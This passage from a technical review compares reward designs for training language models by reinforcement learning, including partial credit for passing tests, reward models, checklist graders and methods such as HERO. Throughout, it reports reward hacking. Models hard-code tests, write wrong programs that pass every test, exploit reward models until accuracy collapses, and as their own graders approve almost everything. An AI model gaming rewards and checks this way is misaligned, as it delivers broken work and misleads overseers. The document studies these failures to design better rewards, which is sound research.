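Here σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the base policy's. It is the average of (p/q − 1)² over the base policy's visits, where p and q are the new and base policies' shares of visits to each state and action. The proof scales the proxy to variance 1, then splits it into a part that follows the true reward and an unrelated part with variance 1 − r². A policy can gain much from the unrelated part only by moving far from the base policy.

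Suppose training changes the reference model's chances to 12%, 86% and 2%. The average pass rate rises from 0.51 to 0.81, and the formula guarantees a success rate of at least 8.9%. A policy that always passes eight tests has nearly the same average pass rate, 0.80, but it is further from the reference model, and the formula then gives no guarantee of success.

The base policy scores 0 on the right-hand side, so a policy that maximises that side can't do worse than the base policy on the true reward, but it may not do better. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where the right-hand side never exceeds 0, even though some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards.

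The guarantee holds only if the base policy has some chance of doing whatever the new policy does. The designer also has to know the correlation r, which is hard to estimate without measuring the true reward. If the base policy never succeeds, every attempt has a true reward of 0 and r is undefined, so the theory can't be applied to the hardest tasks, where partial credit is most tempting.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared a χ² penalty on visits with one on the actions chosen in each state, which is closer to the usual penalty for language models. The two penalties can differ greatly in long tasks. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin kept its actions close to the base policy's but let blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

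| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes care (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as for actions |

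In every case, training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and adding the penalty on visits did better. These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, which a designer normally can't do.

### Training against the worst plausible goal

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same definition but train against the worst case. Many different true rewards could have correlation r with a given proxy. Their max-min method looks for the policy whose return is highest under whichever of these rewards is worst for it. With both rewards scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, it maximises

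r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

Unlike the earlier penalty, this one subtracts the squared proxy gain from χ². It therefore gives a smaller penalty to policy changes that raise the proxy than to changes that don't.

On this scale the base policy scores 0 under every candidate reward. Liu and colleagues report these results:

| Environment | True reward, penalty on visits | True reward, max-min | Worst case, penalty on visits | Worst case, max-min |
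|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Diabetes care | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot answers | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min improved the worst case in all five environments but achieved less true reward in three. Its worst-case scores were still negative, so each policy would do worse than the base policy under some reward with the assumed correlation. The real worst cases may be even lower, because the scores leave out states and actions that the base policy never visits. Liu and colleagues also had to choose r by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case score.

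Part of the improvement came from longer training of the network that estimates visits. With the same extra training, the older method's worst case in traffic improved only to −13,500, so most of the gain there came from the new objective. In tomato watering, however, the older method with extra training reached −1.09, which beats max-min.

A designer who knows more about the goal can do better. A variant of max-min assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration, with unknown weights. It earned a true reward of 16.46 in traffic and 3.65 in the pandemic simulation. Its worst-case rewards were above 0, at 0.20 and 0.65, if the true reward used only the features in the proxy. They fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when Liu and colleagues used the features of the actual true reward, some of which the proxy lacked.

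Another approach is to repair the proxy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a correction to a hand-written reward from preferences between a trained agent's attempts and those of a reference policy. This took far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

### A test suite is also a proxy

None of these results favours binary rewards as such. If the goal is a correct program, passing all the tests is only a proxy. Suppose one policy writes a correct program 50% of the time and otherwise fails the tests. Another writes a correct program 40% of the time and a wrong program that passes every test 20% of the time. Switching to the second policy raises the binary return from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers the chance of a correct program from 0.5 to 0.4. The opening section's audit of AI-written patches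 suggests that wrong programs that pass every test are common.

A graded reward can be a better proxy than a binary one. Suppose one of the ten tests expects a typo in the output, so correct programs pass only nine. The base policy writes a correct program 30% of the time, a program that reproduces the typo and passes all ten tests 10% of the time, and a program that passes two tests the remaining 60% of the time. The pass rate then has a correlation of 0.75 with correctness, while the binary reward has a correlation of −0.22, because only programs that reproduce the typo earn it. Maximising either reward without restraint would still teach the agent to reproduce the typo.

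## Paying for the fraction of tests passed

The fraction of tests passed is a convenient form of partial credit for code, since the tests have to run anyway. In theory it can favour a policy that never solves the task, but it also gives the model something to learn from when every attempt in a group fails. Only experiments can show which effect matters more in training.

### A controlled comparison

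Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained the same models once with the binary reward and once with the pass rate. They used 3,521 Python problems for training and 403 for testing, drawn from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, two collections of programming puzzles. Each run had 768 updates, and each update used 64 problems with 16 attempts at each, so a run produced almost 790,000 programs. Only the reward differed between the paired runs, and no run included a penalty for diverging from a reference model.

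After training, the researchers made 16 attempts at each test problem and reported pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test. If c of n attempts succeed,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If a model solves a problem in 2 of 16 attempts, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@16 is 100%. So pass@1 measures how reliably a model succeeds, and pass@16 measures how many problems it can solve at all.

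| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The two rewards gave almost the same pass@1 in three of the four comparisons, and the pass-rate reward gave a lower pass@1 in the fourth, with Qwen3-4B. The pass-rate reward also gave a pass@16 about two points lower in all four. A model with the same pass@1 but a lower pass@16 solves fewer problems, but solves them more consistently.

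Any one of these differences could be due to chance. In *Agnostics*, two runs with identical settings scored 19.87% and 21.58% on a version of LiveCodeBench. For the first pair in the table, Li and colleagues found 15 test problems that only the model trained with the binary reward solved, and 8 that only the model trained with the pass rate solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The lower pass@16 in all four comparisons is harder to attribute to chance. Still, the results are better evidence that the pass rate doesn't help than that it does harm.

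With the DeepSeek model under GRPO, the pass rate had a clear lead in pass@1 early in training, but the lead shrank to 0.3 points by the end. The early lead was weaker under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

The two DeepSeek models trained with GRPO ended up solving nearly the same training problems, even though partial credit should matter most on problems where the binary reward never gets learning started. Both models solved 2,650 problems and both failed 774. Of the remaining 97, one model solved 52 and the other solved 45.

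### A one-step probe

One possible explanation is that a program tends to pass all of a problem's tests or none, which would make the pass rate nearly binary anyway. Li and colleagues ruled this out. Among groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of attempts had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1. The model was getting plenty of feedback, so the researchers checked whether that feedback led towards correct programs:

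1. They took a model from early in a pass-rate run and found problems on which all its attempts failed.
2. They had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, write solutions, and kept a problem only if one of these passed every test. This left 392 problems.
3. They measured the probability that the model in training gave to the correct program.
4. They made one small GRPO update from the 16 failed attempts, scored by pass rate.
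5. They measured the probability of the correct program again.

The correct program's probability usually hardly changed, though it should have risen if partial credit led towards success. When the researchers added a rewritten copy of the correct program to the group, with a reward of 1, the update made the original noticeably more likely under either reward.

Some algebra helps to interpret this. For a small step size η, the change in the log-probability of the correct program is approximately

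η × (A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + … + A₁₆s₁₆).

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, and sᵢ measures how much making attempt i more likely also makes the correct program more likely. It is the dot product of the gradients of their log-probabilities. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if every attempt has the same s, the sum is zero. The sum is positive only if attempts with higher pass rates also tend to have higher s. A result near zero therefore means that s hardly varied between attempts, or that it was only weakly correlated with the pass rate.

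The probe tracks only one correct program, though most problems have many. The comparison with the added copy is also generous, because the copy is nearly identical to the tracked program. The binary reward gives no update for these groups, so the probe can help explain why the pass rate brings no lasting gain, but not why it would do worse than the binary reward.

Li and colleagues then repeated the probe on 20 random problems, updating on one attempt at a time. In many groups, updating on some attempts made the correct program more likely, while updating on others made it less likely. GRPO always gives some attempts a positive advantage and others a negative one, so this mix alone doesn't prove that the pass rate misjudged them. Whether it did depends on which attempts got a positive advantage and which got a negative one.

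### Which failures the pass rate favours

To find out, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. They counted a failed program as helpful if it was close to the correct one and a small fix would probably repair it. They counted it as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic or on fitting the tests, or was too slow.

Of the 392 problems, 318 had failures of both kinds. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best harmful attempt had a higher pass rate than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 (57.4%), at least one harmful attempt had a positive advantage while at least one helpful attempt had a negative one, so training on the group pushes the probability of that harmful program up and that of the helpful one down.

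One of the problems gives a grid of numbers and asks for each entry to be replaced by the product of all the others, modulo 12345. A brute-force program multiplies all the entries together and divides by each one. On a large grid the full product has so many digits that the program runs out of time, but it still passes 84% of the tests. Another program is closer to a full solution but has a logical error and passes fewer tests, so it gets a lower reward than the brute-force program when the reward is the pass rate.

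Both percentages depend on the judge. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with different instructions and with a second judge, GPT-5.4. These are four of the eight versions:

| Judge and instructions | Problems with both kinds | Best harmful attempt beats best helpful one | Harmful pushed up, helpful pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 318 | 36.5% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, pass rate hidden from the judge | 270 | 37.4% | 41.9% |
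| DeepSeek-R1, stricter definition of harmful | 211 | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4, original | 212 | 28.8% | 23.0% |

A harmful attempt came first in 28.8% to 37.4% of mixed problems across the eight versions. The other figure ranged from 21.5% to the original 57.4%.

A fairly good score could also produce this figure. Suppose a group has eight helpful and eight harmful attempts, and a score puts each of them on the right side of the group's average 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 69% of such groups will contain at least one harmful attempt above the average and at least one helpful attempt below it.

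The 36.5% figure is more informative, because it means that in nearly two thirds of the mixed problems the best helpful attempt scored at least as high as the best harmful one. The pass rate gives some information about how close a program is to success, but it is often wrong.

None of this measures how often a model deliberately cheats. The harmful category combines programs that fit the tests with honest attempts that are too slow or use the wrong algorithm, such as the brute-force program, and Li and colleagues don't report separate counts. A later section covers an experiment that tests exploitation more directly by deliberately adding a bonus to the reward.

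### Giving hard tests more weight

If most of a problem's tests are easy, a program can pass most of them without handling the hard part. *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, describes a reward modelled on the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for solving parts of a problem. Xiaomi's researchers had several models attempt each problem, then sorted its tests into difficulty levels by how often the models' programs passed them. Each level has its own score. Under the strict scheme, a program earns a level's score only if it passes every test in that level and in all easier levels. Under the soft scheme, each test is worth an equal share of its level's score.

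Suppose six of the coding agent's ten tests are easy, three are medium and one is hard, and each difficulty level is worth a third of the reward. A program that passes the six easy tests and two of the medium ones has a pass rate of 0.8. It earns 0.56 under the soft scheme and 0.33 under the strict one.

*MiMo* compares the two schemes with a baseline in a plot but doesn't give the scores. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on one version of LiveCodeBench from 52.3% to 57.8%, but the training also included mathematics problems and several changes to GRPO, so the gain can't be credited to the reward.

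Li and colleagues tried a similar reward on the DeepSeek model with GRPO. They sorted tests into easy, medium and hard, and gave the harder ones more weight. The model reached a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%, slightly below the results with the binary reward and with the plain pass rate. Their reward only approximated Xiaomi's method, since Xiaomi hasn't published some key details.

*Beyond Binary* makes a stronger case for weighting. Before training, its model already found most tests easy. On 53% of the problems in one collection, more than 90% of the tests were ones that the model's programs passed over 80% of the time. Because there are so many easy tests, they can dominate the reward even if each has a low weight. The paper's method, VeRPO, corrects for their number as well as their difficulty. If the model's current programs pass a test with frequency ρ, the test's weight is

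exp(−αρ) / (N(ρ) + δ),

where N(ρ) is roughly the number of tests with a similar ρ, α sets how strongly to favour hard tests, and δ is a small constant. Suppose eight of the ten tests have ρ = 0.9 and the other two have ρ = 0.1. Under the pass rate, a program that passes only the eight easy tests gets 80% of the full reward. Dividing by N(ρ) makes the two sets of tests count equally, which reduces this to 50%. With α = 1, the exponential reduces it further, to 31%.

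VeRPO adds this partial credit to a binary reward for full success. In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters had up to four tries at each problem and saw the test results after each try. The table gives pass@1 on two sets of contest problems.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 30.50% | 31.61% |
| Pass rate alone | 29.64% | 29.41% |
| VeRPO's partial credit alone | 31.14% | 37.62% |
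| Binary, with VeRPO's other changes | 30.64% | 34.68% |
| The same, plus pass rate | 32.00% | 35.75% |
| The same, plus VeRPO's partial credit | 33.07% | 40.44% |

The plain pass rate alone did worse than the standard binary reward on both sets, which agrees with Li and colleagues. VeRPO's full reward scored 8.83 points higher on Codeforces. Partial credit accounts for only some of that gain, because VeRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation and favours solutions that need fewer tries. With those changes in place, adding the pass rate raised the Codeforces score by 1.07 points, and adding VeRPO's partial credit raised it by 5.76.

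When the model had only one try at each problem, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, VeRPO beat the standard binary reward by an average of 1.26 points across six benchmarks. That difference is within the variation between the two identical *Agnostics* runs. The best evidence for weighted partial credit therefore comes from training in which the model can revise its program.

### Starting with partial credit and then removing it

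A designer could also use the pass rate only until the model begins to succeed, then switch to the binary reward. This would keep the early lead and remove the later incentive to stop at partial credit. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 project called DELTA that did this on synthetic tasks to get a model to find algorithms it couldn't produce at first.

In their own version, the DeepSeek model trained on the pass rate for 256 updates and on the binary reward for the remaining 512. It reached a pass@1 of 40.6% and a pass@16 of 57.8%. The switch avoided the lower pass@16 of the pass-rate run, but the results were almost exactly the same as with the binary reward throughout.

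The model could already solve many of the problems, so it had successes to learn from and this was not a hard test of the idea. A warm-up can help most when successes are too rare for the model to start learning from binary rewards.

Successes may have to be very rare before a binary reward stops working. *Agnostics* reports that a model could begin learning from a binary reward with a starting success rate as low as 0.09%. The researchers used groups of 32 attempts and four problems per update. If every problem had been equally hard, about 2.8% of groups would have contained a success, or about one group every nine updates. In the runs on OCaml and Fortran, two languages the model barely knew, the reward was zero for the first several updates and then began to rise. The researchers had also added programming tips for each language to the prompt, which raised the starting success rate slightly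 without changing the reward.

### Rewarding programs that run but pass no tests

For a weak model, even the pass rate may be 0 on almost every attempt. *SecureCodeRL* first benchmarks three coding models, of which the best passed all the tests on 14.3% of problems and the worst on 1.3%. About a quarter of the failures were programs that printed nothing, sometimes because they computed a value but never printed it. A test-based reward gives such a program 0, although the fix may be a single line. *SecureCodeRL* therefore uses the staged reward described in the opening section, which gives 0.2 for valid syntax and 0.6 for printing anything.

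The staged score makes up 60% of the total reward. The other 40% is a security score, which is 1 if a scanner finds no risky code. A program that prints a single character and passes no tests therefore earns

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76.

Passing every test would raise this reward only to 1. A correct program with the lowest security score earns 0.6, less than the program that prints one character does.

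The experiment used a model with 1.3 billion parameters and PPO, and tested each version on 20 problems:

| Training | Valid syntax | Passed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 45% | 0% |
| PPO, first run | 15% | 0% |
| PPO, separate run | 25% | 0% |
| PPO, continued from the first run | 60% | 5% |

The paper presents this as a pilot study in which partial credit helped the model reach its first success. But the 5% is a single program that passed at least one test, and the difference between 60% and 45% is three programs. The other two PPO runs produced valid syntax less often than the model did before reinforcement learning. The paper leaves a comparison with a binary reward to future work, so its results can't establish whether partial credit caused the improvement.

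The reported average rewards don't fit the staged score either. Every program in the test received the full security score, which contributes 0.4 to the total. In the continued run, the 60% of programs with valid syntax should have added at least 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.072, bringing the average to at least 0.47. The paper reports 0.41, which would make sense if the evaluation used the plain pass rate instead of the stages.

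### Why the DeepCoder team refused partial credit

DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter coding model that the Agentica team and Together AI released in 2025, was trained with a binary reward. "We avoid assigning partial rewards," Together AI writes, such as K/N for passing K of N tests. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this was meant to keep the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or settling for simple edge cases.

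The choice seems to have been a precaution, not the result of an experiment. The early experiments that Luo, Tan and colleagues, who ran the project, describe compared training datasets. Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, the page that accompanies the model, says the team dropped a common term from the training objective after seeing it destabilise training, but reports no such observation about partial credit. Together AI again used an all-or-nothing reward for DeepSWE, a later project that trains an agent to fix bugs in real software, and gave simplicity as the reason.

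Even so, *Agnostics* found that models were very likely to learn to exploit credit for passing only the public tests, for instance by hard-coding those tests. The harm to general ability is less certain. On a version of LiveCodeBench, the two models given credit for programs that ran without an error scored 18.57% and 20.16%, against 23.00% for the comparison model, and 20.16% is within the range of ordinary runs. The drop on held-out problems from the training collection, described earlier, was much larger.

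DeepCoder also needed partial credit less than a weaker model would have. Its starting model already solved 53.0% of the LiveCodeBench test problems, and the team filtered some of the training problems by difficulty to keep them within the model's reach. After training with the binary reward, the model solved 60.6%.

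## Continuous scores from learned graders

The pass rate is available only when a task comes with tests. No program can fully check whether an essay follows its instructions, and even a mathematical answer can take many equivalent forms. For such tasks, developers often use a language model to grade the whole answer. A continuous grade can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, but the grader makes mistakes, and training can reinforce answers that score well because of them.

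### A reward model's score

A reward model reads a task and an answer and outputs one number. It learns from pairs of answers with a label marking the better one. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the model's estimate of the chance that the first is better is

sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels. Only differences between scores matter for this, so the scores have no built-in maximum.

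*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward model with rule-based verifiers, which are programs that check whether a final answer is equivalent to the reference answer. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to check, the best rule-based verifier accepted 68% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. With a pass mark of 1, the reward model accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones.

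The researchers then used GRPO to train a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The binary reward did better on problems that were easy to check, averaging 58.3% on four standard tests against 56.4% for the reward model. On problems that were hard to check, the reward model reached 55.1%, while the binary reward reached 47.4%, slightly below the trained model's starting score of 48.2%. The researchers chose the hard-to-check problems because the verifier had rejected a model's answers to them, so some may have been hard to solve rather than hard to check.

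Training on the reward model alone also produced clear reward hacking. On the hard-to-check problems, the average score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, one of the four tests, fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero at step 150. The 55.1% was presumably measured before this drop. On easy-to-check problems, accuracy stayed near 80%.

### The probability of the reference answer

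If a task has a reference answer, the model in training can serve as its own grader. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, have the model write several solutions, s₁ to s_M. For each solution they compute the probability that the model would finish with the answer a, and the probability that it would finish with the reference answer a*. The score of a is

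CER(a) = Σ P(a | sⱼ) × P(a* | sⱼ) / Σ P(a | sⱼ).

This is the average probability of the reference answer, with most weight on the solutions that tend to lead to it. When the reference answer is just "No", it gives credit to "Quantum physics is not deterministic", which an exact-match check would reject.

It also gives wrong answers partial credit. On a problem whose answer was 14, the model's answer of 14 scored 0.752, 13 scored 0.313 and 94 scored almost 0. The formula gives an answer a high score if the solutions that lead to it also make the reference answer likely. It doesn't measure numerical distance, although Xiao and colleagues attribute 13's score to its closeness to 14.

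A wrong answer can therefore outscore the right one. Suppose the model writes two solutions, with these probabilities for the final answer:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After solution 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After solution 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| CER | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Answer A gets the highest score because it only ever follows the better solution.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the average score over the model's own answers equals its chance of matching the reference answer exactly. Both are 0.70 in the example. The average score therefore can't rise while exact matches become rarer, which rules out the kind of collapse that Tao and colleagues saw. But the scores change with the model, and training treats them as fixed, so the updates don't follow the gradient of this average. In the example, the updates would reinforce answer A, which scores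 above 0.70.

The experiments compared this reward with two binary ones, exact match and a rule-based verifier. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Training questions | Model size | Exact match | Rule-based | CER | Mean of rule-based and CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University subjects other than mathematics | 4B | 46.5% | 47.6% | 48.7% | 49.0% |
| University subjects other than mathematics | 8B | 49.5% | 51.7% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
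| Mathematics | 4B | 40.5% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 48.2% |
| Mathematics | 8B | 44.7% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 51.4% |

On mathematics, CER beats exact match by six or seven points but only equals the rule-based verifier. That verifier also recognises equivalent answers but gives no partial credit, so most of CER's gain over exact match on mathematics probably comes from accepting correct answers written in other forms. Xiao and colleagues don't report a test for reward hacking.

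### A checklist and the model's own verdict

Some tasks have no reference answer. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, turn each instruction into a checklist of yes/no questions, such as whether a response has exactly three bullet points. A language model answers each question, and

reward = number of "yes" answers / number of questions.

Grading each requirement separately rewards partial success and can also make the grading more accurate. The researchers measured how often one grader, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with programs that check the same requirements. When it judged whole responses, it accepted 48% of the fully correct ones and 34% of the others. When it judged one requirement at a time, it accepted 87% of the met requirements and 28% of the unmet ones.

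Suppose a task has four requirements, and the ideal reward is 1 for meeting all of them and 0 otherwise. If the grader's errors are independent, these rates give the following mean squared errors:

| Response | One yes/no verdict | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all four requirements | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Meets three | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Meets one | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The checklist is much better at recognising a success, but it overpays near misses.

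Dash and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each kind of reward and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The model started at 73.9%. With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, the checklist raised the score to 84.2% and a single verdict raised it to 80.8%. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the checklist raised it to 85.0% and a single verdict to 85.6%. The checklist helped only with the weaker grader, and even that gain may not come from partial credit, because the checklist also splits the judgement into easier parts. Testing a checklist that gives a reward only when every answer is "yes" would separate the two effects.

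In another experiment, the model in training graded its own responses, so it could get more reward by writing better responses or by answering "yes" more often as the grader. Without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, which fits a grader that approves almost everything. With a frozen copy of the starting model as the grader, the score was 73.8%, so the harm seems to come from training the grader together with the policy. A single yes/no verdict from the model in training would have the same weakness.

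To prevent the collapse, Dash and colleagues also trained the model to grade labelled examples correctly, both from a fixed set and from its own recent responses. They added a penalty for "yes" votes on responses that had failed part of the checklist. With eight votes per question, the model reached 77.0%. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the safeguards would prevent a collapse over 400 steps.

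### Putting a ceiling on the score

A reward model's score has no maximum, so a policy can keep gaining by finding answers that score higher. Fu, Zhao and colleagues studied this in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2026). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots on a reward model of people's preferences. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and had a stronger model judge how often its answers beat the starting model's. In several runs, this win rate began to fall once the average reward-model score passed about 6, although the score kept rising.

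Their remedy compares the score r of each answer with the score r_ref of a reference answer to the same prompt:

reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref).

The reward is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the answer is better than the reference answer, so it lies between 0 and 1. Raising the answer's score from 0 to 2 points above the reference's adds 0.38 to the reward, but raising it from 4 to 6 points above adds only 0.016. The policy therefore has little to gain from extreme scores, where the reward model is least reliable. The ceiling also makes training more stable for the second network that PPO uses to estimate average reward, which has trouble fitting very large values.

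The table gives win rates on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for the length of the answers.

| Treatment of the score | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Scaled by the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The sigmoid made it much less important when training stopped, though it didn't produce a better model than stopping at the right moment would have. It also kept working over a second pass, while scaling by the lowest and highest scores did not. Clipping probably failed because its limits move with the average score, so the policy can keep raising them.

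Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking with GRPO, and suggest that this is because GRPO has no second network. But the lack of a second network can't be a general protection, because the collapse in Tao and colleagues' experiment happened under GRPO.

"Shaping" in this work's title means rescaling the score. Unlike potential-based shaping, this rescaling doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The sigmoid keeps the order of individual answers but can change the order of policies. For example, one policy might always score 1 point above the reference, while another scores 4 above half the time and 1 below otherwise. The second policy has the higher average score (1.5 against 1), but after the sigmoid the first has the higher average reward (0.73 against 0.63).

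### Letting the verdict decide first

When a verifier exists, a designer can combine its verdict with a soft score. The obvious method is a weighted sum:

reward = w × verdict + (1 − w) × score.

*The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) compared binary, continuous and mixed rewards on school mathematics problems. The continuous reward favoured closeness to the right number, confident wording, and signs of step-by-step reasoning. After 200 steps, the model solved 40% of 100 test problems with the binary reward, 28% with the continuous reward, and 33% with each of two mixtures, one that shifted towards the binary reward during training and one that shifted away from it. With one run per reward and so few problems, the seven-point gap between the binary reward and the mixtures could easily be due to chance. According to the abstract, mixtures made training faster and more stable, but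 one of the two had the least stable rewards of all four runs.

In a weighted sum, a wrong answer with a high score can earn more than a right answer with a low one. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the binary reward has weight w, a wrong answer earns at most 1 − w and a right answer at least w, so w must be above 0.5 to prevent this. Reward-model scores can be far larger than 1, and then even a weight of 0.9 may not be enough. Tao and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and got between 55.9% and 58.7% on the easy-to-check tests, which is no real improvement on the 58.3% they got with the binary reward alone.

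Their own method, HERO, uses the score only to rank attempts with the same verdict. Within the successes, and separately within the failures, it rescales the scores to a number u that runs from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The reward is then

failure: −α + 2αu

success: 1 − β + 2βu.

With α = β = 0.05, failures earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and successes between 0.95 and 1.05. No failure can outscore a success as long as α + β is less than 1.

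Suppose the coding agent makes four attempts, two of which pass every test, and the reward model gives its highest score to a failure:

| Attempt | Reward model's score | GRPO advantage from the score alone | HERO reward | GRPO advantage with HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 6 | 0.47 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Success | 2 | −0.78 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Failure | 9 | 1.41 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| Failure | 1 | −1.09 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

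When the score is the only reward, the update mainly reinforces the first failure and discourages one of the successes. HERO gives both successes a positive advantage and both failures a negative one.

HERO also gives up to several times more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the whole method beat both of its ingredients in every setting:

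| Training problems | Tests | Reward model | Binary | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Half of each | Easy to check | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Half of each | Hard to check | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

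Without the extra weighting, the first HERO figure drops from 62.0% to 60.8%, still above the binary reward's score. Raising α and β from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers it to 59.4%. A reward model ten times larger raises it only to 62.8%.

Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, apply the same principle to ranks. They order the G attempts in a group first by verdict and then by the score of a process reward model, and set

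advantage = 2 − 4 × (rank − 1)/(G − 1).

In one run per method, this gave an average of 42.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.4% for the binary reward and 36.0% to 39.5% for weighted sums. The researchers attribute the improvement to giving the verdict strict priority. But the best weighted sum, with w = 0.8, also keeps every success above every failure, so that ordering can't fully explain the improvement.

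Ranking within classes limits reward hacking but doesn't stop it. When Pronesti and colleagues trained for three times as long, the average soft score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and answers nearly doubled in length, while accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.6%. When the reward was simply the sum of verdict and score, the soft score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%.

These methods also depend entirely on the verifier. If it rejects a correct answer, that answer ranks below every accepted one, however high its soft score.

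### When every attempt fails

The verdict protects against the grader's errors only if a group contains both successes and failures. If all four attempts in the example had failed but kept their scores, HERO's advantages would be the same as those computed from the score alone, including 1.41 for the attempt that scored 9, however small α is. Most groups on the hardest tasks contain only failures, so the soft score determines almost every update on those tasks.

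Whether this helps depends on why some failures score higher than others. Some may be correct answers that the verifier rejected, some may contain most of a correct solution, and others may only look convincing. Tao and colleagues' results suggest that the ranking was useful on balance. Using the score only among failures raised accuracy on the easy-to-check tests from 59.4% to 61.4%, while using it only among successes gave 60.3%. Ranking the failures helped even though most were probably wrong, since the training problems were easy to check.

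Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, argue that no failure should ever have a positive advantage. In one batch from early in a GRPO run with graded rewards, 18% of all attempts were failures that had one, because they were less bad than the rest of their group. Their method replaces the group mean in the advantage formula with

baseline = max(lowest reward that counts as correct, group mean).

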